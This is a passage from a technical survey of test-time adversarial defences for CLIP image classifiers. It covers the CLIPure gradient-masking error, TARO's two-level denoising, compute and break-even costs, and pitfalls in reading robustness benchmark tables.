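Here $z_t$ is the noisy embedding and $b$ is the text embedding of "a photo of a.", a template without a class name. CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It assumes that $\log p(z)$ rises with $\cos(z, b)$, so it treats embeddings closer to $b$ as more likely to be clean.

Both variants scale the embedding to a unit vector $u$ and repeat the update

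$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\, \nabla_u \log p(z),$$

rescaling $u$ before each step. They take ten steps with a step size $\eta$ of 30. The rescaling matters because CLIP's similarities ignore length. Without it, the team struggled to exceed 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

These are the results as *CLIPure* first reported them. The attack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column compares running times on CIFAR-10. The DiffPure results are for conventional classifiers.

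| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Time relative to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 95.2% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 1 |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 44.4% | 6,167 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 27.8 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 1.14 |

On 13 further zero-shot datasets at 4/255, CLIPure-Cos averaged 67.4% robust accuracy, more than twice FARE's 32.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy. It appeared to remove nearly all the damage from attacks while adding 14% to CLIP's running time, which would have solved the problem if the results had held up.

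On Stanford Cars, CLIPure-Diff kept 65.9% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255. Accuracy should not rise with the attack budget, but it did here, as in ATAC's results. Zhang and colleagues first attributed the increase to random noise in the method.

### Differentiating through an inner optimisation

An attacker who targets the whole system needs the gradient of the final loss with respect to the pixels, and the path from one to the other runs through every purification step. Write a step as $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta \nabla G(z_k)$, where $G$ is the quantity that the purifier lowers, such as $-\log p$. The step already contains a gradient, so its own derivative contains a second derivative:

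$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta\, \nabla^2 G(z_k).$$

The attacker multiplies these matrices together across all steps. The term $-\eta\nabla^2 G$ describes how the correction changes with the input.

PyTorch, the software library that CLIPure uses, drops this term by default. Unless a program sets `create_graph=True` when computing the inner gradient, PyTorch returns the values without recording how they depend on $z_k$. The purifier's output is the same either way, so the omission is easy to miss. Without that record, the attack treats each correction as a constant and replaces the whole matrix with $I$.

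A single purification step in one dimension is enough to make the attack fail. Let $G(z) = z^2$ and $\eta = 1.5$, so that the purifier returns

$$z_1 = z_0 - 1.5 \times 2z_0 = -2z_0.$$

Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" when $z_1$ is negative and "dog" when it is positive. The clean input is $z_0 = 0.2$, which gives $z_1 = -0.4$, so the output is "cat". The attacker may move $z_0$ by up to 0.3 and wants to raise $z_1$ above zero.

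The correction at $z_0 = 0.2$ is −0.6. If the attacker treats it as fixed, the step becomes $z_1 = z_0 - 0.6$, with a derivative of +1. The attacker therefore raises $z_0$ to 0.5, which the real purifier turns into −1.0, and the classifier still outputs "cat". The missing term is the correction's own derivative, $-1.5 \times 2 = -3$, so the correct derivative is $1 - 3 = -2$. Using this derivative, the attacker lowers $z_0$ to −0.1, which the purifier turns into +0.2, and the output changes to "dog". The defence looks robust to the first attack only because that attack moves $z_0$ in the wrong direction.

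Expectation over transformation does not fix this mistake, because averaging 20 gradients that all lack the same term does not restore it. Wesego and Rooshenas point out that attacking a random purifier with an inner optimisation requires both the averaging and the full derivative.

### The corrected results

Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing dependence and ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 again.

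| Variant | Reported robust accuracy | Corrected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 88.0% | 0.0% |

The two researchers propose a competing defence, so they had an interest in this outcome. But the revised version of *CLIPure* confirms the fault, noting at the start of its experiments that the attacks were not genuinely adaptive and that the setting had obscured the gradients. In new tests reported in an appendix, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut CLIPure-Cos's accuracy to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CLIPure-Diff kept an average accuracy of about 59% over 13 datasets under Square Attack, but BPDA reduced it to 0.1%.

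CLIPure-Diff adds random noise, which may explain part of its resistance to Square Attack, since noisy scores make it hard to tell which changes help the attack. BPDA did poorly against DiffPure but succeeds against CLIPure-Diff, probably because CLIPure-Diff leaves most of CLIP's clean predictions unchanged, so treating it as if it changed nothing is a reasonable approximation.

The revision is inconsistent about which results still hold. Its abstract still gives the old accuracies, its closing summary calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust" despite the 0.1%, and a table still credits CLIPure-Diff with 94.6% under BPDA. The comparison with fine-tuned encoders under Square Attack is also doubtful. It lists FARE and TeCoA at 73.45% clean accuracy, almost exactly plain CLIP's 73.48%, although the same paper elsewhere gives them 61.1% and 54.2%. The team may have tested plain CLIP in place of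 both.

### Why the cosine objective could not repair an image

CLIPure-Cos fails for a reason that has nothing to do with software. If $u$ and $b$ are unit vectors, the gradient of their cosine similarity is $b - \cos(u, b)\,u$, so every step stays in the plane that contains the original embedding and the blank template. After any number of steps, the purified embedding has the form $\alpha u_0 + \beta b$, where $u_0$ is the original embedding. Its score for class $k$ is

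$$\alpha \cos(u_0, g(t_k)) + \beta \cos(b, g(t_k)).$$

The second part depends on the class names and the template but contains nothing about what the image shows. If $\alpha$ is positive, purification can only rescale CLIP's original scores and add a bias towards classes whose sentences resemble the template.

The large step size makes the embedding oscillate on the way to that result. Suppose the image and the template have a cosine similarity of 0.2, which puts them 78 degrees apart. The first step swings the embedding 88 degrees, about 10 degrees past the template. The second swings it back to within 9 degrees of where it started. After ten steps, it is 20 degrees from its starting point, with $\alpha \approx 0.87$ and $\beta \approx 0.35$. In the earlier example, where the attack gave dog a lead of 0.039 over cat, dog would still lead cat by 0.034 after purification, apart from the fixed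 bias between the two class names.

Zhang and colleagues say this oscillation is why clean accuracy survived such large steps. It also explains the accuracy under attack. Averaged over the 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos kept 3.56% under Square Attack and plain CLIP kept 3.61%.

The same calculation suggests how the original attack lost its gradient. Unlike in the one-dimensional example, the reversals cancel over ten steps, so most of the gradient that remains still points in the right direction. But repeated rescaling shrinks it by a factor of about $10^{12}$, and half-precision arithmetic would round the result to zero. This fits the paper's description of an attack in which backpropagation stopped at the end of the purification loop.

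These results do not rule out test-time optimisation in general, as Wesego and Rooshenas say explicitly. They conclude that a defence of this kind must be shown to withstand an attack that differentiates through its optimisation loop. The same applies to TTC and CSR, which also take gradient steps on each image.

### TARO: two noise levels instead of one

TARO (temporal adversarial rectification optimization), the defence that Wesego and Rooshenas propose, returns to pixels and to the choice of noise level. Strong noise suppresses the perturbation but loses detail, and weak noise keeps both. TARO uses the two together. At each iteration it does the following:

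1. Add weak noise to the current image and denoise it, which gives a fine estimate $u_f$ of the clean image.
2. Add stronger noise to the current image and denoise it, which gives a coarse estimate $u_c$.
3. Form the target $u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$.
4. Take a gradient step that moves the image towards this target.

The main CIFAR-10 settings use 20 iterations and $\gamma = 1.4$. If the coarse estimate of a pixel value is 100 and the fine estimate is 110, the target is 114, so TARO goes past the fine estimate and exaggerates the detail that the strong noise removed. The variant TARO-AA adds a network trained on adversarial perturbations, so it depends on the attacks in its training data.

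With $\gamma = 1$ the coarse estimate cancels out and only the fine one remains, so comparing this setting with others shows how much combining the two helps. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 85.9% to 87.0%, which is less than the 1.8-point standard deviation of the 87.0% figure. Clean accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.1%. At $\gamma = 3$, robust accuracy fell to 55.8%. Against these attacks, the second noise level adds little robustness, and most of TARO's accuracy comes from repeated denoising at a single level. The second level helped more against attacks with an l2 budget.

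The headline result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 88.3% robust accuracy, compared with 51.3% for DiffPure, with 93.4% clean accuracy. But this test approximates the gradient through the purification loop with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop, robust accuracy was 71.1% for TARO and 87.5% for TARO-AA. They used only 128 images because the attack requires so much computation, so the 71.1% is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

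The full-loop attack can be weaker than the approximate one. Score-Opt-O, an older purifier that uses one noise level at a time, kept 74.2% accuracy against the full-loop attack, more than TARO, but is listed at 65.0% under the approximate attack. It is therefore unclear whether either attack comes close to the worst case for these purifiers.

The two researchers also tried DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser tends to keep. On samples of 64 images, it reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy, while TARO-AA kept 90.1%. DiffBreak limits how visible its changes are instead of capping the change to each pixel, so these accuracies are not comparable with those at 8/255.

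Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO only with conventional classifiers trained on a fixed set of classes, not with CLIP. Because TARO returns an image, an operator could place it in front of CLIP's encoder, but zero-shot use would again require a diffusion model that covers any subject a user might photograph.

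## What the defences cost in computation

Plain CLIP encodes each image once and compares the result with stored text embeddings. A test-time defence adds computation to every query, and the amount depends on how many forward passes (which turn an image into an embedding) and backward passes (which compute gradients) it runs. A backward pass typically takes one to two times as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

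### Passes through the encoder

The published procedures imply the following counts for one image. A careful program can save a pass or two by reusing embeddings.

| Defence | Forward | Backward | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 1 | 0 | |
| TTE, nine views and the original | 10 | 0 | |
| AOM, ten noisy copies | 11 | 0 | |
| ReACT-CLIP | 14 | 0 | |
| DBD | 32 | 0 | |
| R-TPT, 64 views | 64 | 0 | Text encoder: two forward passes and one backward pass per class |
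| TTC, two steps | 5 | 2 | |
| TTC, five steps | 8 | 5 | |
| Hedge Defense, 20 steps | 21 | 20 | |
| CSR, gate leaves the image alone | 2 | 0 | |
| CSR, gate corrects the image | 6 | 3 | |
| DiffPure | 1 | 0 | One pass through the diffusion network per denoising step |

TTC's gate, for example, requires encoding both the incoming image and a noisy copy. Each counterattack step then takes one forward and one backward pass, and a final forward pass classifies the result.

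A gate saves computation only if it runs before the most computationally intensive part of the defence. The strong-noise gate from *Beyond False Stability* does this with one extra forward pass, and lets 90.3% of clean images skip the defence. With a five-step counterattack behind this gate, a clean image needs an average of 2.6 forward and 0.5 backward passes, compared with 7 and 5 if every image were counterattacked.

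ReACT-CLIP's gate saves no time. Malik and colleagues count 14 forward passes per image: the original, two noise probes, ten noisy copies and one altered view. Their pseudocode encodes the ten copies before it checks the gate, so clean and attacked images both take all 14. If the gate were checked first, an image that needs no correction would take only four passes. Correctly classified clean images would then average about 4.5 passes, since the gate left 95.4% of them alone.

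R-TPT's work on the text encoder adds little accuracy beyond the vote over views. *Beyond False Stability* found that it added less than half a percentage point to either clean or robust accuracy on ViT-L/14.

Diffusion purification needs the most computation because its denoising steps must run one after another through a second large network. A purifier that starts 100 steps from the clean end makes 100 passes through that network. In the *CLIPure* comparison, DiffPure takes 6,167 times as long as plain CLIP, so an image that CLIP classifies in 3.4 milliseconds would take DiffPure about 21 seconds. TARO denoises twice in each of its 20 iterations, so it makes at least 40 denoising passes.

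### Measured times

Nie and colleagues timed seven systems on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Their default encoder is ViT-B/16.

| System | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 3.37 ms | 3.37 ms |
| TTE | 5.43 ms | 5.41 ms |
| Anti-adversary | 32.39 ms | 32.44 ms |
| TTC | 33.24 ms | 35.13 ms |
| R-TPT | 176.45 ms | 176.20 ms |
| Hedge Defense | 184.43 ms | 189.34 ms |
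| CSR | 4.16 ms | 26.18 ms |

Two of the paper's printed averages don't match these rows. The paper reports 35.19 ms for TTC and 189.34 ms for Hedge Defense, but the rows average 34.19 ms and 186.89 ms.

Running time depends on whether passes can run in parallel as well as on how many there are. TTE encodes about ten images in 1.6 times the time that plain CLIP needs for one, because the GPU can process them together. Counterattack steps must run one after another, since each starts from the result of the previous step. Hedge Defense takes about 9 ms per step, and CSR's three steps add 22 ms, or about 7 ms each. At these rates, TTC's times correspond to three or four steps, which matches neither of its usual settings of two and five.

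TTC's gate also saves almost no time, since clean images take only 2 ms less than attacked ones. Either the program computes the counterattack before applying the gate, or the gate sends most clean images on to the counterattack. CSR's gate clearly works on the images timed. If every correction adds 22 ms, the gate can have wrongly triggered corrections for at most about 4% of the clean images.

Deng and colleagues report 26 ms for TTC, 35 ms for AOM and 44 ms for their own FPT-Noise, using the ViT-B/32 encoder on V100 cards, which are older data-centre GPUs. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches instead of 196 and needs roughly a quarter of the arithmetic, so these times can't be compared with those from the RTX 4090.

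In Deng and colleagues' results, AOM takes longer than TTC even though it computes no gradients. The program probably encoded AOM's noisy copies one at a time, because 35 ms divided by 11 passes is 3.2 ms, about what a single pass takes on the RTX 4090. Encoding the copies together might well have made AOM faster than TTC, so small differences between published times may reflect the programming more than the method.

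### When attackers set the load

CSR's average time depends on how many queries are attacks. If their share is $\pi$, the average in milliseconds is

$$T(\pi) = 4.16\,(1 - \pi) + 26.18\,\pi.$$

Nie and colleagues report an average of 15.17 ms for CSR, which is $T(0.5)$ and assumes that half of all queries are attacks. The average is 4.38 ms with 1% attacks and 26.18 ms with 100%. They describe R-TPT as about 12 times slower than CSR. By the same formula, R-TPT is 40 times slower at an attack rate of 1% and 6.7 times slower at 100%.

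For an ordinary service, CSR is therefore faster than its published average. But the people who send the images control how often the correction runs, and anyone who triggers the gate on every query raises the load about sixfold. An image triggers the gate if its embedding changes enough under blurring, even if it doesn't fool the defended system, and a standard attack on the public CLIP weights produces such images.

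Suppose one card handles 100 clean queries per second, one at a time, which occupies it for 416 ms of each second. An attacker can use up almost all the remaining time with 22 triggering queries per second, compared with 140 ordinary ones. The ratio is worse for Backdoor as Probe, which takes about 15 times as long on attacked images as on clean ones. TTE and R-TPT take the same time for every image, so an attacker cannot slow them down in this way.

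An operator could cap the number of corrections per second. The system would then have to refuse flagged images above the cap or classify them with plain CLIP, and the second option would let an attacker switch off the defence by flooding it. Spare capacity for the worst case avoids this problem, but the operator then has to pay for enough hardware to spend 26 ms on each image instead of 4 ms.

### Memory and batching

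When a program runs only a forward pass, it can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass reuses many of those results, so the program must keep them for every layer.

A rough count shows the scale. ViT-B/16 represents an image as 197 vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 layers. If each layer keeps about 12 arrays of that size, at two bytes per number, one image needs

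$$12 \times 12 \times 197 \times 768 \times 2 \approx 44 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 44 MB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough to counterattack about 500 images at once.

Prompt tuning needs far more memory, because the gradient passes through the text encoder for every class. The text encoder paired with ViT-B/16 also has 12 layers, and it represents a sentence as 77 vectors of 512 numbers. Storing ten such arrays per layer takes about 9.5 MB per sentence. One query therefore needs 0.35 GB with the 37 classes of Oxford Pets and 9.5 GB with ImageNet's 1,000, so the same card could tune prompts for only two ImageNet queries at a time. R-TPT's running time also depends on the number of classes, so its 176 ms may not hold for other datasets.

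A busy server normally processes queries in batches, because running one image at a time leaves much of a graphics card's capacity unused. TTE's nine additional views took about 2 ms, or 0.23 ms each. If separate images in a large batch also took 0.23 ms each, plain CLIP could classify over 4,000 images per second instead of about 300. TTE would then take ten times as long as plain CLIP instead of 1.6 times, because its views would use capacity that other queries could have filled.

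Batching works differently for the two kinds of optimisation:

- **Counterattacks** can share a batch. Each image has its own perturbation, and the gradient for one does not affect the others.
- **Prompt tuning** gives each image its own class sentences. Plain CLIP compares a batch of 64 ImageNet images with 1,000 stored text embeddings, but R-TPT has to compute 64,000 new ones.

Gates complicate batching even for counterattacks. The strong-noise gate flags 9.7% of clean images, so a batch of 64 clean images contains at least one flagged image 99.8% of the time. If the server counterattacks the whole batch whenever an image is flagged, the gate saves almost no computation. The server can collect flagged images into separate batches to keep the saving, but some users then wait longer.

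### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Adversarial fine-tuning has a one-time cost. Afterwards, the tuned encoder classifies an image in a single forward pass, as plain CLIP does. If training takes a total time $T_{\text{train}}$ and a test-time defence adds $\Delta t$ to each query, the defence has used more computation than the training after

$$N^* = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{\Delta t}$$

queries. Measuring both in forward passes removes the hardware from the comparison. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison models on TinyImageNet with two-step PGD. Each training image then needs two forward and two backward passes for the attack, and one of each for the update. Assume ten epochs over 100,000 images, and count a backward pass as two forward passes. Training then costs the equivalent of nine million forward passes.

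A second estimate uses measured times. Training PMG-AFT takes ten epochs of 849 seconds each on two cards, or 16,980 card-seconds. Dividing this by the extra milliseconds that Nie and colleagues measured gives the last column below. The estimate treats all cards as equally fast and ignores differences between encoders. In every row except the last, 1% of queries are attacks.

| Defence | Break-even by passes | Break-even by time |
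|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 150,000 queries | 94,000 queries |
| R-TPT | under 143,000 | 98,000 |
| TTC, two steps on every image | 1.1 million | 570,000 |
| TTE | 1.0 million | 8.2 million |
| CSR | 8.2 million | 16.8 million |
| CSR, attacks only | 820,000 | 740,000 |

The two estimates agree within about a factor of two for every defence except TTE, whose views add little time on an otherwise idle GPU. At one query per second, R-TPT passes the time-based break-even point in just over a day, and CSR passes it in about 195 days.

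The break-even points rise in proportion to the computation used for training. A run of 100 card-hours, about 21 times the PMG-AFT figure, would raise the break-even by time to 2.1 million queries for R-TPT and 356 million for CSR. But an operator who downloads an encoder that someone else has tuned does no training, so every test-time defence uses more computation from the first query.

A test-time defence therefore saves computation over fine-tuning only when queries are few or the defence leaves most images alone. A service that runs R-TPT or Hedge Defense on every image soon uses more computation than fine-tuning would have. The remaining reason to prefer the defence is that fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy, although counterattacks can lower it too.

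## What the benchmark tables measure

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far come from tests in which the attacker knows CLIP but not the defence. There are reasonable arguments for testing this way, but the tables that do so are hard to compare with one another.

### Attacking plain CLIP and scoring the defended system

The usual test has three steps:

1. For each image $x$ with label $y$, attack the static model $C$ to find an image $z^*$ within the budget that raises the loss of $C$.
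2. Give $z^*$ to the defended system and record its answer, $C(D(z^*))$.
3. Report the share of images for which this answer is $y$.

This is a defence-unaware attack. Xing and colleagues give the attacker the weights and gradients of the deployed model but not "the test-time operations made by the end user". Deng and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Liu and colleagues. The test is also convenient because researchers can use one set of attacked images for every defence and don't have to differentiate through a gate or a repair loop.

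The test uses only one permitted version of each image, $z^*$, so its result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound is fairly tight for plain CLIP, since step 1 searches for images that fool the same model that step 2 scores. It may be very loose for a defended system, because step 1 doesn't search for images that still fool the model after $D$ is applied.

Liu and colleagues argue that the test reflects real deployments because anyone can download CLIP's weights, while operators usually keep their test-time defences private. This argument is somewhat convincing. The test measures protection against someone who posts altered images online to fool whatever system picks them up. That person doesn't know which defence each system uses, and the public CLIP model is the obvious thing to attack.

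The objection comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An operator can replace a leaked key at once, but replacing a leaked method means designing a new one. The methods discussed here are already public, and so is the code for TTC, CSR and DBD. An attacker who doesn't know which one an operator has chosen can run several of them and look for an image that fools them all. Only a defence's random draws resemble a key, because they change with each query, but an attacker can average over them.

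Hiding only the user's class sentences from an attacker has already failed as a defence. Xing and colleagues describe earlier work on prompt tuning that assumed the attacker had the model but not these sentences. Sheng and colleagues later found that attacks computed with one sentence template still worked when CLIP used another.

A single attack isn't enough to measure how well a defence holds up, even in the easier case where the attacker doesn't know about the defence and attacks plain CLIP. Nie and colleagues ran two such attacks at a budget of 4/255 on six datasets of general objects. R-TPT kept 36.2% accuracy against 50-step PGD but 28.4% against APGD, and TTC kept 14.7% against PGD but 0.6% against APGD.

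### What "AutoAttack" stands for

Standard AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks, but some results labelled "AutoAttack" come from only part of the ensemble. According to their appendix, Nie and colleagues ran only APGD for their "AutoAttack" columns, with 50 iterations instead of the standard 100. Deng and colleagues say they used the standard version, but they also report a result for PCAM, which has too few classes for the standard ensemble. Liu and colleagues report results for the full ensemble and for each of its four attacks.

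The difference matters less than it seems in a defence-unaware test. The published software runs the four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the model still classifies correctly. The first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, makes plain CLIP misclassify almost every image, so almost all the adversarial images that the defence receives come from that one attack.

The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. These are averages over six datasets with ViT-B/16 and a budget of 4/255:

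| Attack | Plain CLIP | R-TPT | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 0.1% | 45.0% | 69.8% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.1% | 48.8% | 68.5% |
| Full AutoAttack | at most 0.1% | 45.0% | 69.8% |

The ensemble leaves plain CLIP with at most 0.1% accuracy because it includes the attack in the first row. Both defences have exactly the same accuracy under the full ensemble as under APGD with cross-entropy. DBD scores higher under the ensemble than under its targeted component alone, which would be impossible if the ensemble took the worst case over attacks on the defended system.

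AutoAttack's strength is also specific to the model it attacks, so finding plain CLIP's weaknesses more effectively does not necessarily produce images that are better at fooling a defended system. In the tests of Deng and colleagues at 1/255, replacing ten-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered TeCoA's accuracy from 26.4% to 23.3% and PMG-AFT's from 28.6% to 26.6%. But it raised Anti-adversary's accuracy from 24.1% to 30.8% and AOM's from 27.1% to 32.3%. Part of AOM's rise comes from an implausible 29.2% on Country211, where its clean accuracy is 12.9%.

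Hedge Defense and TTC do much worse under AutoAttack in the same tests. Hedge Defense falls from 20.4% to 0.07%, but that is exactly plain CLIP's score, so the test may have left the defence out. TTC falls from 39.2% to 6.9%, and an ablation of FPT-Noise suggests that TTC's gate is the cause. FPT-Noise kept 46.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack when its own gate was replaced with TTC's. Although AutoAttack was not designed to evade the gate, the embeddings of its images probably drift more under weak noise, which would make the gate classify the images as clean and stop the counterattack.

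Liu and colleagues list AutoAttack among adaptive attacks, but the label can mislead because AutoAttack adapts only its own search settings, such as the step size. The attack includes the defence only if the evaluator runs it on the whole defended system.

### Comparing 66.4% with 56.9%

At a budget of 4/255 on general objects, Nie and colleagues report 0.6% for TTC, 28.4% for R-TPT and 66.4% for CSR. Deng and colleagues report an average of 56.9% for FPT-Noise. Both papers call the attack AutoAttack, so CSR seems to lead by 9.5 points. But the two tests have little in common:

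| | CSR, 66.4% | FPT-Noise, 56.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 4/255 | 1/255 |
| Datasets | 6, general objects | 16, all types |
| Encoder | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
| Attack | APGD, 50 iterations | AutoAttack, described as standard |
| Averages flips and crops (TTE)? | No | Yes |

The choice of datasets alone changes the averages by more than the apparent lead. CSR averages 52.4% over all 16 datasets under the same attack, while FPT-Noise averages 73.5% on the six general datasets.

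The papers' test conditions match most closely for ten-step PGD at 1/255 with ViT-B/32 on all 16 datasets. Here the order is reversed, with FPT-Noise at 55.1% and CSR at 40.6%. Even this comparison is uncertain, because TTC averages 39.2% in one paper and 31.0% in the other under nominally the same conditions. If differences in set-up can shift one defence by eight points, they could account for more than half of the 14.5-point gap between FPT-Noise and CSR.

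A paper's average also depends on how it weights the datasets. Nie and colleagues claim that CSR improves on the best earlier test-time defence, R-TPT, by 18.1 points under APGD. Their results reproduce this number if each of the four groups of datasets has equal weight, so that two scene datasets count as much as six datasets of general objects. Giving each dataset equal weight instead raises the lead to about 22 points.

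### FARE at 7% and at 65%

The results for fine-tuned encoders disagree far more. Xing and colleagues found that FARE's average robust accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255 was 1.5% after training at 1/255 and 3.7% after training at 4/255. Nie and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 65.4% for FARE on general objects at the same attack budget, just below its clean accuracy of 66.6%.

The table restricts both papers to the six general datasets. The FARE encoder in the first row is the one trained at 4/255.

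| Test at 4/255 | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | TTC, clean | TTC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, 10-step PGD | 66.5% | 7.2% | 71.7% | 27.8% |
| Nie and colleagues, 50-step PGD | 66.6% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 14.7% |
| Nie and colleagues, APGD | 66.6% | 65.4% | 73.3% | 0.6% |

The clean accuracies are almost the same, but under attack TTC is far ahead of FARE in one paper and far behind it in the other.

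Training data could explain part of this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, and Nie and colleagues used baselines tuned on ImageNet. But Liu and colleagues also tested a TeCoA encoder tuned on ImageNet, and its accuracy on the pets, flowers, food and cars datasets fell from 32.1% to 7.6% under 100-step PGD at 4/255. On the same four datasets, the accuracy of Nie and colleagues' TeCoA encoder fell only from 39.0% to 35.8% under 50-step PGD.

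Nie and colleagues used ViT-B/16 for these results, while the other two teams used ViT-B/32. This difference is also unlikely to be the main cause, because when Nie and colleagues tested TeCoA on ViT-B/32 at 1/255, it lost 2.7 points on the four datasets, about as little as on ViT-B/16.

The likeliest explanation is that the teams attacked different models. Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights of the deployed model, which for FARE means the fine-tuned encoder. Nie and colleagues probably computed the attacks on plain CLIP and passed the same images to every system. This is an inference, but two features of their results support it:

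- **The budget hardly matters.** On general objects, FARE keeps 66.0% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 65.8% under 50-step PGD at 4/255. A direct attack should do much more damage with four times the budget.
- **Some attacks help.** At 1/255, TeCoA's accuracy on aircraft rises from 5.2% to 7.9%. An attack that raised TeCoA's own loss would very rarely turn its wrong answers into right ones.

If the inference is correct, the 65.4% shows that perturbations made for plain CLIP rarely transfer to FARE, and doesn't measure how well FARE resists an attacker who has its weights. In the *CLIPure* comparison, which used a larger encoder, FARE's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 32.4%, about half its clean accuracy.

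Neither table compares the two kinds of defence under equally strong attacks. Xing and colleagues attack FARE directly but test TTC only with attacks computed on plain CLIP, which favours TTC. Nie and colleagues seem to test both with attacks computed on plain CLIP, which favours any encoder whose weights differ from the original. A fair comparison would attack each deployed system as a whole.

### When the attack gives away the label

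Another odd result is on Country211, a dataset of photographs labelled by country, where CSR classifies 16.6% of the clean photographs correctly but 22.9% after ten-step PGD at 1/255. CSR must therefore classify some photographs correctly only after they have been attacked.

The attacker's use of the true label can explain this, as it does for ATAC. Suppose a photograph was taken in Norway, but CLIP finds it slightly more similar to "Sweden". Let $m$ be Norway's lead in similarity, so $m = -0.01$. An untargeted attack lowers Norway's score further although CLIP is already wrong. If the attack reduces the lead by $a$ and the defence moves it back by $c$ times that amount, the final lead is

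$$m - a + ca = m + (c - 1)\,a.$$

With $a = 0.11$ and $c = 1$, the defence restores the clean image's lead of −0.01, and the answer is still Sweden. With $c = 1.5$, the lead becomes +0.045, and the answer is Norway. The answer changes because the defence reverses the attacker's push and overshoots the starting point, not because it uses any evidence of Norway in the photograph.

The formula also predicts that a defence with $c > 1$ benefits from a stronger attack, because $a$ is then larger. This happens with CSR, whose average accuracy over the 16 datasets rises from 58.1% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 to 64.4% under 50-step PGD at 4/255, above its clean accuracy of 62.9%. As with ATAC, the result at the smaller budget is also an upper bound for the larger one, so CSR's true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 58.1%, and the APGD result lowers that bound to 52.4%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge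 the gain over clean accuracy and suggest that adversarial images contain information about the direction of the decision boundary.

Liu and colleagues' results from attacks that used CLIP's predicted labels also fit this explanation. When CLIP misclassifies an image, reversing such an attack moves the image back towards the wrong class. On aircraft, where clean CLIP reaches about 27%, DBD's accuracy was 71.9% with true labels and 26.3% with predicted ones. Across all six datasets, switching to predicted labels lowered DBD's accuracy by 25.6 points and raised R-TPT's from 48.2% to 51.3%. R-TPT averages views without stepping beyond them, so it benefits little when the attack uses the true label. The attack budgets may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain why the two defences' accuracies moved in opposite directions.

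The standard AutoAttack software limits this leak because it doesn't alter images that the model already misclassifies, so these images contain no trace of the true label. That may be why DBD's accuracy under AutoAttack (69.8%) is so close to its clean accuracy on the same datasets (68.6%), while its accuracy under PGD was 92.4%.

For CSR, the nearest available test is the comparison of attack objectives on ImageNet at 4/255. CSR's clean accuracy there is 62.5%.

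| Objective | CSR | TTC | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal, PGD | 60.3% | 2.7% | 46.2% |
| Label-free, PGD | 49.7% | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| Targeted, PGD | 46.9% | 25.4% | 46.7% |
| Targeted, APGD | 45.0% | 6.2% | 46.3% |

The cross-modal attack pushes the image embedding away from the correct class's sentence, so reversing it moves the embedding directly towards the correct class. Reversing a label-free attack only restores the clean embedding, which CLIP may already have misclassified. Reversing a targeted attack moves the embedding away from one wrong class, but not specifically towards the correct one. If CSR benefits from the correct label, it should do best against the cross-modal attack, and it does, by more than 10 points.

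This supports the explanation but does not prove it. CSR's 60.3% on ImageNet is still below its clean accuracy, unlike the result on Country211. The attack objectives may also differ in how far they move the embedding or how often they trigger CSR's gate. TTC does best against targeted PGD, so that attack is not harder for every defence. Attacking with CLIP's predicted labels, as in the test of DBD, would distinguish between these explanations.

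The comparison lowers the upper bound on CSR's true robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 to 45.0%. The bound would be lower still if it counted only the images that CSR classifies correctly under all the attack objectives.

### A checklist for reading a robustness table

1. **Find the model that the attacker differentiated.** If it was plain CLIP, the result measures how well the defence handles attacks meant for another system.
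2. **Check that the baselines faced the same kind of attack.** A fine-tuned encoder that loses almost nothing at 4/255 has probably not faced a direct attack.
3. **Look past the attack's name.** The components, loss, iterations and step size decide what "AutoAttack" or "PGD" means in a given table.
4. **Match the budget, encoder and datasets before subtracting.** Recalculate the average if one paper weights groups and another weights datasets.
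5. **Look for a defence that both papers tested.** If its scores differ by eight points, a gap of five between two other defences means little.
6. **Compare robust with clean accuracy on each dataset.** A surplus suggests label leakage or an error. Replacing the robust score with the clean one gives a more cautious average.
7. **Compare budgets.** If accuracy rises with the budget, the lower result at the smaller budget also limits the larger one.
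8. **Use the lowest score across objectives.** At least one attack should be targeted, and at least one should not use the true label.
9. **Check that one configuration produced the whole row.** Some results for TTC and DBD rely on settings chosen to suit the attack, which an operator cannot know in advance.

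## Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack searches for an image that fools the whole system $C(D(\cdot))$, including the defence. The attacker can differentiate through the defence, approximate it, or attack a single part of it, such as the gate.

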